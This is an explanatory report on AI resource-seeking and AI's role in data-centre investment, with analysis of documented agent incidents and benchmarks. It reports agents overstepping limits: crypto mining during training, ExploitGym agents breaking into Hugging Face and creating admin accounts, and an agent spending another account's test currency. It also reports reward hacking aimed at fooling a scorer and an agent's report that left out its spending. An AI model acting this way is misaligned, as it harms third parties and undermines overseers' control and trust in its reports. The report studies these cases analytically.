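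Other philosophers question whether the mathematics supports the conclusion. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it is for a means to "promote" a goal, and examines whether existing accounts can support his conclusion. David Thorstad's *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* argues that theorems like Turner's do not establish that AI systems are likely to seek power in ways that would disempower humanity.

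Turner and colleagues disagree with Gallow less than their papers' titles suggest, since both conclude that rational choice leans towards keeping options open. Turner and colleagues call this power, while Gallow denies that it is power or resources in the ordinary sense. Whether buying chips keeps options open depends on what the purchase uses up, including money, time and the goodwill of people who might object. Compute probably fits the thesis better than most resources, because a system that runs on chips can use more of them directly and for many purposes. But a system that can finish its work on its existing machines gains nothing by acquiring more.

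Sienicki and Sienicki precisely state the uncontroversial core of the argument. Suppose a system gains extra options without using any time or resources, keeps all its old ones, and nothing else changes. The best expected outcome it can reach may not rise, but it cannot fall, because the system can always ignore the new options. Real acquisitions take time and can provoke a response, and the argument assumes that neither happens. It also concerns only the best available policy, so it leaves open whether a trained system would notice the new options or use them well.

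Training could make AI systems more or less likely to seek resources. Developers train systems for particular tasks, so a randomly chosen goal is a poor model of the outcome. But Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, notes that people may deliberately train AI systems to acquire resources, because this would make the systems better at valuable work.

So far, models seem to do little resource-seeking unprompted. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) had seven leading models act as system administrators on isolated Linux machines and looked for cases in which a model resisted shutdown, evaded oversight or gathered resources beyond what its task needed. After correcting for mistakes by the AI judges that read the logs, they estimated rates of zero to about 5% per model, over 2,800 tasks in all. Each task allowed at most 25 turns, so the finding may not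 carry over to a system that runs for months.

### Whose aims does the purchase follow?

Azarm and colleagues measure power-seeking as a surplus, the gap between what a model acquires and the minimum it needs. A surplus is a good reason to investigate, but careless and cautious buyers also end up with one, so to find out who directed a purchase, you need to know what would have changed it.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent roughly as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to block a pipe completely is not an agent, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

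Their main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square nine times out of ten, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. If the experimenters start putting the cheese mostly on the left, the mouse starts going left once it has had time to learn this. It also adapts if the ice begins to send it the wrong way more than half the time. But if its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, it stops adapting to the ice. This shows that the mouse values its position only as a means to the cheese.

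The same sort of experiment can test who directs a purchase. An actor directs a purchase if changing that actor's aims, and no one else's, would change the purchase. For an AI system, the test is whether giving it a new objective would change the purchase to suit that objective, while people's aims and the system's knowledge, skill and permissions stayed the same.

A chip order can change when an AI's objective changes without changing to suit that objective. If a chatbot's objective changed so that it refused to write computer code, customers would leave and its maker would order fewer chips. But the chatbot would not have chosen its answers for their effect on the order. It would give the same answers even if they had no effect on chip orders.

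An honest purchasing agent also raises a difficulty. Give it a different objective and it will buy different things, as a company would find if it replaced an honest human buyer with a crook. So to identify AI-directed acquisition, the new objective should be a specific one: the aims of the people responsible for the system, including any limits they set. Write *P*(*h*, *a*) for the purchase that results when these people have aims *h* and the system has objective *a*. The AI-directed part of the purchase is then

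*P*(*h*, *a*) − *P*(*h*, *h*)

where the second term is what the same system would have bought if it had pursued exactly what the people wanted. For an honest purchasing agent the difference is zero.

Directing a purchase is different from causing, influencing, starting or authorising it. A popular AI model causes data-centre construction much as a popular car causes road building. A model's forecast can influence an order even if the model's objective had no effect on the forecast. An agent can start a purchase by placing the order while its owner's aims determine what it buys. A manager who authorises a purchase could have stopped it, but may have had no view on whether the right quantity was 100 or 120.

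| Case | Example | What the purchase follows | AI-directed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a product people want | A cloud company buys chips because more people use a chatbot | The aims of customers and executives | No |
| AI as a planning tool | Managers base an order on a model's demand forecast | The managers' aims | No, unless the system's objective biases the forecast |
| Delegated acquisition | An agent rents servers within the budget its owner set | The owner's aims | No |
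| Acquisition beyond authority for an assigned task | An agent uses another team's cloud account to finish its job sooner | The task people set, but not their limits | Yes, as to the excess |
| Acquisition for a goal of the system's own | An agent rents servers to run copies of itself that nobody asked for | The system's objective | Yes |

Acquisition beyond authority is the most debatable row, because people set the task and the agent is trying to complete it. But a system that gave their limits the intended weight would not have used the other team's account, so what the agent took there counts as AI-directed under the test. If the agent stops using the account once it no longer helps with the task, it wanted the account only for the task. If it keeps using the account anyway, it probably has some other goal.

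The test cannot separate actors who want exactly the same thing. Kenton and colleagues run into this problem when a person and a robot share one goal, and their procedure labels the pair a single agent. If an AI system and a chief executive both favour the largest possible data centre, you can't tell from the order alone whose aim produced it. You would need to see what happens when their aims differ.

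### A planner that orders too many chips

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to plan its chip orders. Next year's demand is equally likely to be any number between 75,000 and 125,000 chips. Each missing chip would cost the company as much in lost business as each idle chip would cost in wasted spending. The agent recommends 120,000 chips, and the managers approve.

The standard way to choose such an order is to raise it until the probability that demand will be no higher than the order equals

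cost of a missing chip ÷ (cost of a missing chip + cost of an idle chip)

With equal costs this is one half, so the company needs 100,000 chips, the middle of the range. The agent has recommended 20% too many, which could have happened in at least three ways.

It might have made a forecasting error. If it counted one customer's order twice and put demand between 95,000 and 145,000, the midpoint would be 120,000.

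The managers might have chosen a bad target. After an embarrassing shortage, they told the agent to treat a missing chip as nine times as costly as an idle one. The fraction is then nine tenths, and nine tenths of the way from 75,000 to 125,000 is 120,000.

Or the agent's forecast and target might both be correct, but training might have given it a preference for compute, so that it tends to rate a plan more highly the more chips the plan provides. If each extra chip earns a bonus worth 0.8 times the cost of an idle chip, the fraction rises from 1 ÷ 2 to 1.8 ÷ 2, which is again nine tenths.

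The managers see the same recommendation each time, perhaps with the same confident explanation. Changing one thing at a time separates the causes:

| Change | Forecasting error | Badly chosen target | Preference for compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120,000 | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Engineers correct the forecast | 100,000 | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Managers weigh missing and idle chips equally | 120,000 | 100,000 | 120,000 |
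| Engineers remove the bonus for compute | 120,000 | 120,000 | 100,000 |

The purchase of the extra 20,000 chips is AI-directed only if the agent ordered them because it preferred to have more compute. If the agent made a forecasting error, it caused the surplus, but no one was aiming for it, and a human analyst could have made the same mistake. If the managers set a bad target, the surplus results from their instruction and would disappear if they changed it. Even if they never wanted 20,000 idle chips and the order did not serve their real aims, the surplus is a human mistake rather than something the agent was aiming for.

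The managers' approval doesn't change this classification, but it can change the amount. If they had a correct independent estimate and a rule against exceeding it by more than 10%, they would have cut the order to 110,000 and halved the AI-directed part. When nobody checks, it can be hard to tell who or what is responsible. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish harm that an AI system drives from harm that arises from how people, institutions and software interact. A surplus could come from both if a biased planner works for managers who assume that the finance department has checked the planner's figures.

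An AI planner's preference for compute might come from someone else. If a chipmaker supplied the planner and secretly trained it to order too much, the surplus would serve the chipmaker's aims. Kenton and colleagues warn that results like these depend on which variables the investigator includes. If a model of the situation leaves out a decision, whatever that decision directly affects can look like a decision itself. An investigator who left out the chipmaker would wrongly conclude that the planner was the source of the surplus.

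In practice, engineers may not be able to find and remove the bonus among billions of numbers. They could instead rerun the planner with one fact changed, such as that any surplus chips will go to a site where they cannot run AI models. If the surplus vanishes, that suggests the planner prefers compute that AI systems can use. If it remains, the planner may simply add a fifth every time. Kenton and colleagues would not count such a planner as an agent in this respect, just as they don't count a thermostat that behaves the same way after someone replaces the heater with a cooler. They would look at the process that created the planner, since a thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. A capable planner might also recognise the rerun as a test and behave differently, which would make a clean result less reassuring.

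### How an AI system could obtain more compute

A system that sought compute for its own purposes might earn the money to buy it. Thompson, an economist, considers a superintelligent system that gives no weight to human welfare and needs zinc to make paperclips, which it can buy or steal. It gains most from theft that goes unpunished, less from buying, and least from theft that people punish. If people are better off punishing a theft than tolerating it, they will punish it, so the system does better by buying. By the same reasoning, a system seeking compute might sell its services and pay its cloud bills on time, and the cloud company's records would show a good customer.

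Taking compute would mean using stolen passwords, diverting chips from other jobs or spending someone else's cloud credit. This could get a system running on existing machines, but it is a poor explanation for a construction boom. Thompson points out that even a very powerful system cannot steal goods that people haven't produced yet. In his bleakest scenario, people can threaten to produce only what they need to survive, and a patient system then does better by paying them in advance. A system seeking data centres that don't exist yet would likewise need people to keep building them.

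An AI capacity planner could influence purchases through biased advice, without having money or breaking into any system. It would never place an order, and its managers could still refuse its recommendations. A 1% bias in the advice behind $700 billion of spending would shift $7 billion, and it would be indistinguishable from ordinary forecasting errors. To have an effect on that scale, the same bias would have to appear at several companies, which could happen if they all relied on the same model or on models with similar training.

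Persuasion goes further than biased advice, because it changes what people believe or want before they choose. A system can learn to persuade without being told to. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal to train online recommendation systems on a model's predictions of users' clicks instead of the actual clicks, in the hope that the systems would have no reason to change users' opinions. But if engineers build the model from records of how past users responded, the system's behaviour still depends on how its recommendations change people. Similarly, a planning agent that learns from managers' approvals could learn which arguments win approval for large orders.

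Persuasion also complicates the test of direction, because the test holds people's aims fixed. If an AI system persuaded executives to order data centres, they would sincerely want them, and their orders would match their aims. Detecting the system's influence requires comparing those orders with the aims the executives held before it began advising them.

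## Have AI systems acquired compute or money without being asked?

AI agents have used chips, accounts and money that nobody had offered them. The documented cases are few and tiny by data-centre standards, but they are the most direct evidence available of AI systems gathering resources. People who have studied the same incidents disagree about what the agents were doing.

### What the agents took

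*Let It Flow* (2025) reports that ROME, a coding agent, mined cryptocurrency during its training, using some of the GPUs its developers had provided. Mining means doing calculations for a digital currency's network in the hope of earning coins. The developers were training ROME with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and software adjusts it towards whatever earned a high score. They had authorised it to run code and use tools inside a sandbox, mostly for programming tasks. No task included mining or required it, so it is unclear what goal the mining served.

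The developers found out early one morning, when Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported suspicious traffic from their training servers. At first they suspected a badly configured network or an outside intruder. But the alerts recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs, and their times matched episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started these actions itself. It had also opened a connection to a computer outside the developers' network. *Let It Flow* reports that the mining took compute away from training and raised costs, but gives no figure for the chips, hours or coins.

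In May 2026 another agent ran up a $6,531 bill with Amazon's cloud service in a single day. What kind of case this was depends on the agent's authority and goal, which can't be determined from the bill. If the operator had given it a cloud account and a job with no spending limit, and it rented servers for that job, this was delegated acquisition with an unwelcome result. If it knowingly spent past a limit, the excess was AI-directed. It might also have lost track of machines it had already started and ordered more, in which case the overspending was an error that served nobody's aims. This kind of acquisition is at least hard to miss, because Amazon charges for it.

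The largest incident took place in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing used other people's computing resources to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, from 9 to 13 July the agents stored credentials, data and attack programs in another user's account on an outside service. They also took over an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it to run code and relay traffic. At Hugging Face, they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

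OpenAI had not authorised any of this. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which they had to produce working attacks on particular software flaws, and OpenAI had given each an isolated computer and a service for installing software. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but it did not intend the agents to reach the internet or one another. According to OpenAI, the agents broke into Hugging Face to do better on the test.

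Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. Three days later, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on the company's own systems, and on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files in the outside storage account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with the break-in. OpenAI had also missed earlier signs. On 27 June, its staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run and advised there was no need to stop it.

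Although the number of machines involved was modest, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board and that 700 of them later took part in the attack. OpenAI had invited METR, a non-profit research group that tests AI models, to examine the records.

A smaller case from the same company involved something that works like money. On 26 June 2026, an internal research model from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol family was updating a prototype program for trading cryptocurrency. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own* quotes the assignment, which called for working contracts (small programs) on Sepolia, a practice version of the Ethereum network. Publishing a contract requires a fee in Sepolia's own currency, which has no monetary value.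 Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* reports that OpenAI had supplied no funds and had not given the agent permission to spend any it found.

The agent first tried services that give out free test currency. When they failed, it checked 362 addresses whose keys were publicly available, found one with enough funds, and used it to pay the fee so it could finish the assignment. Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* quotes reasoning in which the agent questioned whether this was ethical, then justified it by calling the funds abandoned and worthless. Its final report did not mention the spending.

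OpenAI discovered the case on 25 September, 91 days later, while reviewing the activity of older models, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s agent ran out of crypto while completing a task*. The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent* notes that the account paid only the network's fees and that the agent moved no currency to another wallet.

### How often do models do this?

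Incidents like these don't show how often AI systems acquire resources unasked, because companies publish cases that somebody noticed and nobody counts the times when nothing happened. According to The Paypers, OpenAI has cautioned that its disclosures do not indicate how often its models misbehave. A benchmark can measure a rate because it also counts the runs without misbehaviour. In the SysAdmin benchmark, Azarm and colleagues found power-seeking in zero to about 5% of each model's tasks. They gave each model ten system-administration jobs in a row in one conversation, choosing jobs that a model could finish without extra power but where extra power might look useful, such as creating a user account with limited rights.

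They ran every model through the sequence ten times under each of four conditions. In one, the model received only the jobs. In the other three, it also received a warning that it would be terminated if its pass rate was low, a notice that reviewers would look for shortcuts, or both. An AI judge then read every command and the model's stated reason for it, looking for five kinds of power-seeking, including resource acquisition, which covered hoarding, collecting unneeded data and diverting compute from other work.

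Resource acquisition was rare, averaging 0.87% across the seven models before correction for the judge's mistakes, compared with 2.38% for unrequested changes to the environment. GPT-5 mini scored 3.7%, which accounted for more than half of the total. But its overall rate of power-seeking after correction was only 0.28%, the second lowest of the seven, so its resource score may reflect the judge's mistakes more than the model's behaviour.

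The judge flagged 51 of the 2,800 tasks, and human reviewers agreed with it on 40. They checked only a sample of the remaining 2,749 and assumed that the rest were clean too, so they may have missed some cases. The judge does seem able to detect such cases, since it flagged all 40 runs in which Azarm and colleagues told one model outright to acquire privileges and resist termination.

Threatening a model with termination did not increase power-seeking. The uncorrected rate was 1% with the threat alone and 2% with no manipulation. Task length mattered much more, with models showing power-seeking in 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns but only 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. Some of the flagged behaviour was confusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest corrected rate, 5.56%, partly because it could see the names of its upcoming jobs and started on them uninvited, guessing what each required.

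SysAdmin's jobs always had a legitimate route to success, whereas ExploitGym's often did not. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and it suspects that some of them are impossible. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those mentioned on the agents' message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be mentioned as a solved one. The agents were also more likely to use the board the longer OpenAI let them reason, which fits the pattern in SysAdmin.

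According to METR, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If that means at least 20,000, no more than 6% of them used the message board and no more than 3.5% joined the attack. These shares are close to the SysAdmin rates, although the models were newer and the behaviour was far more serious. A low rate gives limited comfort to a company that runs agents in bulk, since 3.5% of 20,000 is 700 agents.

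Researchers have also asked models what they prefer. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models repeatedly choose between two outcomes from a set of 50. In some outcomes an AI system gained 100 or 100,000 GPUs, while others involved saving lives, receiving money or preventing a shutdown. The models made each choice with no context and again while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, for a total of 122,500 choices per model. A statistical model then turned the choices into a score for each outcome, with "no change" fixed at zero.

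The main results concern how stable the scores were, and they cover the GPU outcomes only as part of a group about AI systems gaining capacities, which also includes internet access. The order of preference within this group hardly changed with the context, with an average correlation of 0.96 between rankings from different contexts, where 1 means an identical order. Relative to everything else, though, outcomes in the group moved by an average of 2.7 places out of 50, and 19% of the comparisons between contexts showed a statistically significant shift. The rate at which models traded these outcomes against gaining $1 million typically varied by a factor of about 2.3.

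A model with a fixed preference for compute should value GPUs about equally whether it is writing an essay or a Reddit post. These results fit that idea poorly, but they don't rule out a weaker preference that appears in some situations. Trhlik and colleagues also cannot tell whether the context changed what a model preferred or only what it assumed its user wanted. Choosing between two sentences about GPUs takes no effort, whereas the agents in the incidents had to work for what they took.

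### Resource seeking, or a way to get the score?

People who see the incidents as early resource seeking can point out that the agents had ordinary goals, such as passing a test or publishing a contract, and that ordinary goals are enough for instrumental convergence. OpenAI described an earlier example in similar terms in 2024. Its o1 model was attempting a security exercise whose target had failed to start. ZME Science's *Chat GPT's new O1 model escaped its environment* quotes OpenAI as saying that "when that goal proved impossible, it gathered more resources". The resource was wider access to the computer running the test.

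80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and writes about AI risk, calls the Hugging Face break-in a clear example of a misaligned AI model acting in the real world, and notes that the same acts would have been illegal for a human. The agents took credentials, storage and servers, and shared what they found. One posted 14 sets of Hugging Face credentials to the message board, where agents working on other tasks could use them.

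Some security specialists think this overstates what happened, because the agents were doing what OpenAI had asked and the instructions and barriers were at fault. The test-currency case fits this reading well. The agent asked for free currency first, used a single account and spent only the fee. A system that was building up funds would have had little reason to stop there. But the task does not explain why the agent treated somebody else's account as available. Engadget and Protos both quote OpenAI's conclusion that the model replaced the account holder's permission with its own judgement about whether anyone would be harmed.

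These readings are partly compatible, because an agent can seek resources in order to complete a task. Under the test in the previous section, this counts as AI-directed acquisition if the agent ignored limits that people had set. For the buildout, the important disagreement is whether such an agent would keep acquiring resources once it had got past its obstacle. Activity on the message board was concentrated on unsolved tasks, which suggests that it would not.

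"Completing the task" doesn't quite describe what the Hugging Face agents were doing either. OpenAI's summary of the incident describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of the tasks, while its full report describes the same actions as a by-product of trying to solve the evaluations. Both descriptions make sense if the agents were pursuing the score instead of the skill it was supposed to measure, which researchers call reward hacking.

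OpenAI and METR agree on that but differ on what the agents hoped to find. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions to the tasks, while METR concludes that they mainly wanted to understand how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers. But they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the answers, so they held back and looked for a way to fool it. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built such a check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed without accessing Hugging Face.

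This makes the surplus hard to measure. The agents needed nothing from outside to get the score, but they mistakenly believed they needed much of what they took. An investigator who compared what they took with the minimum needed, without knowing about this belief, could easily conclude that they wanted servers and credentials for their own sake.

Training had probably encouraged the habit. In one example from OpenAI's report, an agent had to give a social-media post a particular time, but the site had no way to set it. The agent took more control of its computer than it was allowed, used that control to change the time, and was rewarded by the training software. OpenAI found that this sort of probing became more common over the course of one training run behind the model that drove most of the attack. Agents can learn to seek things outside the task if doing so scores well often enough,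 even if they have no general theory of the value of resources.

Other evidence suggests that the tendency was not confined to one experiment. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, a report published alongside the models, describes them as more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. METR (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol on its own software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Cheating is different from acquiring resources, but a model that often cheats will sometimes need to acquire resources to do it.

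Reward hacking does not fully explain the attack. According to METR, some agents risked their own scores in experiments to learn something useful to the others. An agent that cared only about its own score would not do that. OpenAI suspects that the cooperation spread from exercises that trained models to work together through an official tool. That is plausible, but it means that the group pursued a shared project that no one had assigned and that some members could only lose by joining.

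ROME's mining does not fit any of these explanations well. It did not help with the tasks, so it was not a shortcut to a score, and *Let It Flow* does not report that the agent used any proceeds. The developers call what happened "instrumental side effects" of letting an agent use tools under reinforcement learning. The phrase is hard to interpret, because an instrumental act serves some further goal and a side effect does not.

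The mining may have been a by-product of exploration. Reinforcement learning depends on exploration, since a model must try varied actions before the useful ones can be rewarded. If an agent sometimes runs a mining program without affecting its score, training is unlikely to encourage or remove the behaviour. If mining had raised the score, it should have become more frequent, but the developers saw no clear pattern over time. This is weak evidence, because firewall alerts are a crude way of counting how often it happened. A better test would be to rerun the training with mining made unprofitable and see whether the agent still did it.

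The ROME incident is an anecdote until somebody runs such a test. The developers' section on the incident describes their logs but does not reproduce them. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this kind of evidence. They compare research on "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, with 1970s attempts to teach language to apes. They argue that the ape researchers were too quick to see human traits in their subjects, relied too heavily on anecdote and description, and lacked a clear theory of what they were looking for.

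In the test-currency case, Engadget wrote that the agent hid what it had done, whereas OpenAI wrote that the final answer "did not disclose" the spending. An agent might leave out a detail because it expects trouble or because it writes short summaries, and one final answer isn't enough to tell which. The recorded question about ethics makes an innocent omission less likely, since the agent had noticed that the payment was questionable, but it doesn't prove that the agent planned to deceive anyone.

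The evidence is much better for the Hugging Face incident, which happened after Summerfield and colleagues wrote. METR had more than 70,000 messages and files, plus about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' reasoning, in which they openly discuss fooling the scorer at length. Their intentions therefore don't have to be guessed from a single odd act. However, the agents had made small alterations to about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, and METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the material, though it calls them often unreliable. OpenAI also supplied the transcripts and could redact the report.

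The Hugging Face and test-currency agents acquired resources beyond their authority, and there is good evidence that they did so to complete an assigned task or score well on it. ROME's agent also took compute without permission, but it is unclear whether it had any objective in doing so. In none of these cases was a system clearly building up compute for a lasting goal of its own.

The Hugging Face records might not reveal such a goal even if one existed. The natural test is whether agents give up their resources once a task is over, but most of these agents never reached that point, because their runs ended or OpenAI shut them down. OpenAI's staff had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, and on 19 July agents running a different model used material left from the earlier activity to regain control of an internal system.

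OpenAI later measured how often a model compromised outside infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers get. This is somewhat more reassuring, because a strong and settled drive for resources should be harder to suppress. However, the result is preliminary and comes from the company with the most interest in it. Companies also often test and train models without those protections, as OpenAI was doing in July.

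### Next to $200 billion a quarter

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $26,000 a second on data centres and other long-lasting assets from July to September 2026, according to their results. At that rate, they spend as much as the $6,531 cloud bill in a quarter of a second.

ROME has no published figure, so the table uses a deliberately high guess of 1,000 GPUs mining for 30 days at a rental price of $3 per GPU-hour. The table also includes the cost of the AI services that METR used, through free credits from OpenAI, to investigate the Hugging Face incident.

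| Item | Value | Time the four companies take to spend it |
|---|---|---|
| Test currency on Sepolia | $0 | none |
| Amazon cloud bill | $6,531 | 0.25 seconds |
| METR's investigation | about $400,000 | 15 seconds |
| ROME's mining, high guess | $2.2 million | 83 seconds |

OpenAI's report does not give the cost of the computing that the Hugging Face agents used. Renting 41 servers, a storage account and one small application for a few days would normally cost far less than the $400,000 spent on the investigation.

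Acts like these did not produce the buildout. Matching one quarter's spending would take about 31 million bills the size of the cloud bill, and reaching even 1% of it would take more than 300,000. Undetected cases could make the total larger, but an extra $2 billion a quarter would have to appear in somebody's accounts. The agents also took or rented existing machines rather than having new ones built, and the four companies were ordering GPUs in bulk well before any of these incidents.

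The comparison measures expense, though, which is a poor guide to danger. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no budget, yet they gained administrator-level control over one of its computing clusters. The test currency was worthless, but the agent would have needed only a slightly different argument to spend a small amount of real money. The sums also depend on what people give agents access to. ROME could divert GPUs because its developers had connected it to some, and companies are now giving agents cloud accounts, payment details and authority to place orders.

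## How far do AI systems already shape what people decide to build?

AI agents do most of their spending with permission. A company that gives an agent a cloud account usually wants it to rent machines, and an engineer who asks an AI tool to improve a chip hopes to use the result. Authorised uses like these can change how many data centres people order, so they probably affect the buildout much more than agents acquiring resources without permission.

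### Agents that decide how much a job needs

When you give an agent a job, you see the result and later get the bill, but the agent decides as it works how many files to read, how often to retry, whether to start helper agents and what storage to set up.

Databases are one of the few things AI agents set up that anyone has counted. Among customers of Databricks, a data-management software company, agents create 80% of new databases and 97% of the environments for developing and testing them, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). At Neon, a database service that Databricks bought in 2025, the agents' share of new databases started at 0.1%. Gilbane's *Databricks to acquire Neon* (2025) already put it above 80% in May of that year, so most of the rise had happened by then. The 80% and 97% figures come from Databricks' *State of AI Agents* (2026), which covers only the company's own customers. Those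 customers' use of systems in which several agents share a job grew by 327% in four months.

The share of databases that agents create can be very different from the share of compute they use. Neon can create a database in half a second, and agents often need one only briefly. Suppose that of every 100 new databases, agents create 80 that run for an hour each and people create 20 that run for 30 days each. The agents' databases run for 80 hours in total and the people's for 14,400, so agents account for just over half a percent of the running time. If the agents' databases ran as long as the people's, their share would be 80%.

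Databricks links the trend to "vibe coding", in which a person describes an app in ordinary language and an agent builds it. The agent works out that the app needs a database and creates one. This is delegated acquisition in the earlier table of cases, because the agent creates the database to serve the person's aim.

Coding agents also add to the load on services that other companies run. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, makes 2.6 million commits (saved sets of changes) a week on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this is 4.5% of the site's public commits and quotes GitHub's chief operating officer as saying the company is "pushing incredibly hard" on capacity. GitHub's managers are responding to customers who use the service more, so AI influences their decisions here as a product people want.

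According to Anthropic figures reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 of the company's agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on its most-used internal platform. Anthropic analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month, or roughly one per agent every 80 seconds, day and night, which is too many for a manager to approve each one. An automatic monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000. But the monitor looks for dangerous behaviour, so it would be unlikely to block a harmless but wasteful experiment.

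### When an agent triples its token use

Imagine an accounting firm whose agent checks 10,000 invoices a month. Each check uses 200,000 tokens, and the firm pays $5 per million tokens, so a check costs $1 and the monthly bill is $10,000. After an update, the agent starts two helpers for every invoice and has them repeat its work. Each check now uses 600,000 tokens and costs $3. What happens to the bill depends on the limit that the firm has set:

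| Situation | Invoices checked | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 10,000 | $10,000 |
| After it, with no limit | 10,000 | $30,000 |
| After it, with a $15,000 limit | 5,000 | $15,000 |
| After it, with a $10,000 limit | 3,333 | $10,000 |

The agent has tripled the firm's demand for compute if there is no spending limit. Under the $10,000 limit, it has changed only how much work gets done, leaving 6,667 invoices unchecked. A manager may well raise the limit to clear them, but can also refuse. The bill could even fall, because if checking an invoice is worth $2 to the firm, the agent is no longer worth using at $3 per invoice, and a manager who notices will switch it off.

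If the helpers catch mistakes that the firm would gladly pay to avoid, the extra spending is delegated acquisition. If the developers rewarded the agent for correct answers during training without penalizing token use, they gave it a badly chosen target, like the managers who made their chip planner too cautious about shortages. The extra spending is AI-directed only if the agent starts helpers because it prefers to use more compute. If the spending is wasteful, a badly chosen target seems much more likely than such a preference, since developers can easily overlook a cost that customers pay.

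An increase in tokens per job can still affect how many chips people order. If the average job on Amazon's Bedrock service now takes three times as many tokens as a year ago, the service's nearly 17-fold growth in tokens means the number of jobs grew less than sixfold. Customers pay for the tokens whether they come from more jobs or longer ones, so Amazon's managers have a commercial reason to build either way. But a forecast that assumes 17 times as much useful work would overestimate what customers will keep paying for, and Amazon would have too many chips if agents later used fewer tokens per job.

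### Chips, schedules and forecasts

Google has described how it uses AI in its own computing infrastructure in more detail than most companies have. Its coding agent AlphaEvolve, based on Gemini models, starts with a program and an automatic test. According to Google Cloud, the models propose changes to the program, the test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round.

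One of AlphaEvolve's results was a better rule for Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. When a machine runs out of memory before its processors are fully used, the spare processors sit idle because no further job fits. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide compute, according to Google DeepMind (2025). Servers make up about 60% of the roughly $200 billion that Alphabet plans to spend in 2026, so 0.7% of this year's servers alone would be worth about $840 million.

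AlphaEvolve made one heavily used routine in Gemini 23% faster, which cut the model's training time by 1%. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that engineers now regularly use the agent to help design TPUs, Google's own AI chips, and that they built one of its circuits into the next generation. In two days, AlphaEvolve found better rules for what to keep in fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. Google has also used an older system, AlphaChip, to arrange the components on several generations of TPU, although some outside researchers dispute that it beats existing methods.

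These improvements all let Google do more work with the same hardware, but they don't necessarily lead it to buy less. If a task takes 1% less compute and the lower price leads customers to order 0.5% more tasks, Google needs about 0.5% less compute overall. If they order 2% more, it needs about 1% more. Economists call this a rebound effect, and it can also cause a country to burn more fuel when engines become more efficient. Because Alphabet is still short of capacity, Google has probably used the recovered compute for waiting work rather than cancelling hardware orders.

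AlphaEvolve belongs in the table as a planning tool. Engineers write the test, and changing what it rewards would change the resulting program or circuit. They can also inspect the scheduling rule, which VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* describes as simple code that people can read and correct. The circuit is a slightly harder case. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, calls it counterintuitive, so engineers presumably relied more on testing it than on recognising a familiar design. A hidden preference for more compute could survive in the circuit only if it did not lower the test score.

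Scheduling also affects capacity planning, the forecasting that determines how many machines a company buys. A planner who sees that machines are 95% full will order more, and how full they are depends partly on the scheduler. A bias would have more effect in a tool that many companies shared. In July 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) announced that any of Google's cloud customers could use AlphaEvolve. But each customer writes its own test, so a shared bias is less likely than if they all bought the same finished forecast.

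### Faster researchers want more chips

AI may affect the buildout most by making AI research more productive. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own research and development Claude performs. Mint reports that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, on which "led" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude either led or collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work. It did none of the work fully autonomously, which would mean finding a problem, solving it and putting the solution into use with no human involved.

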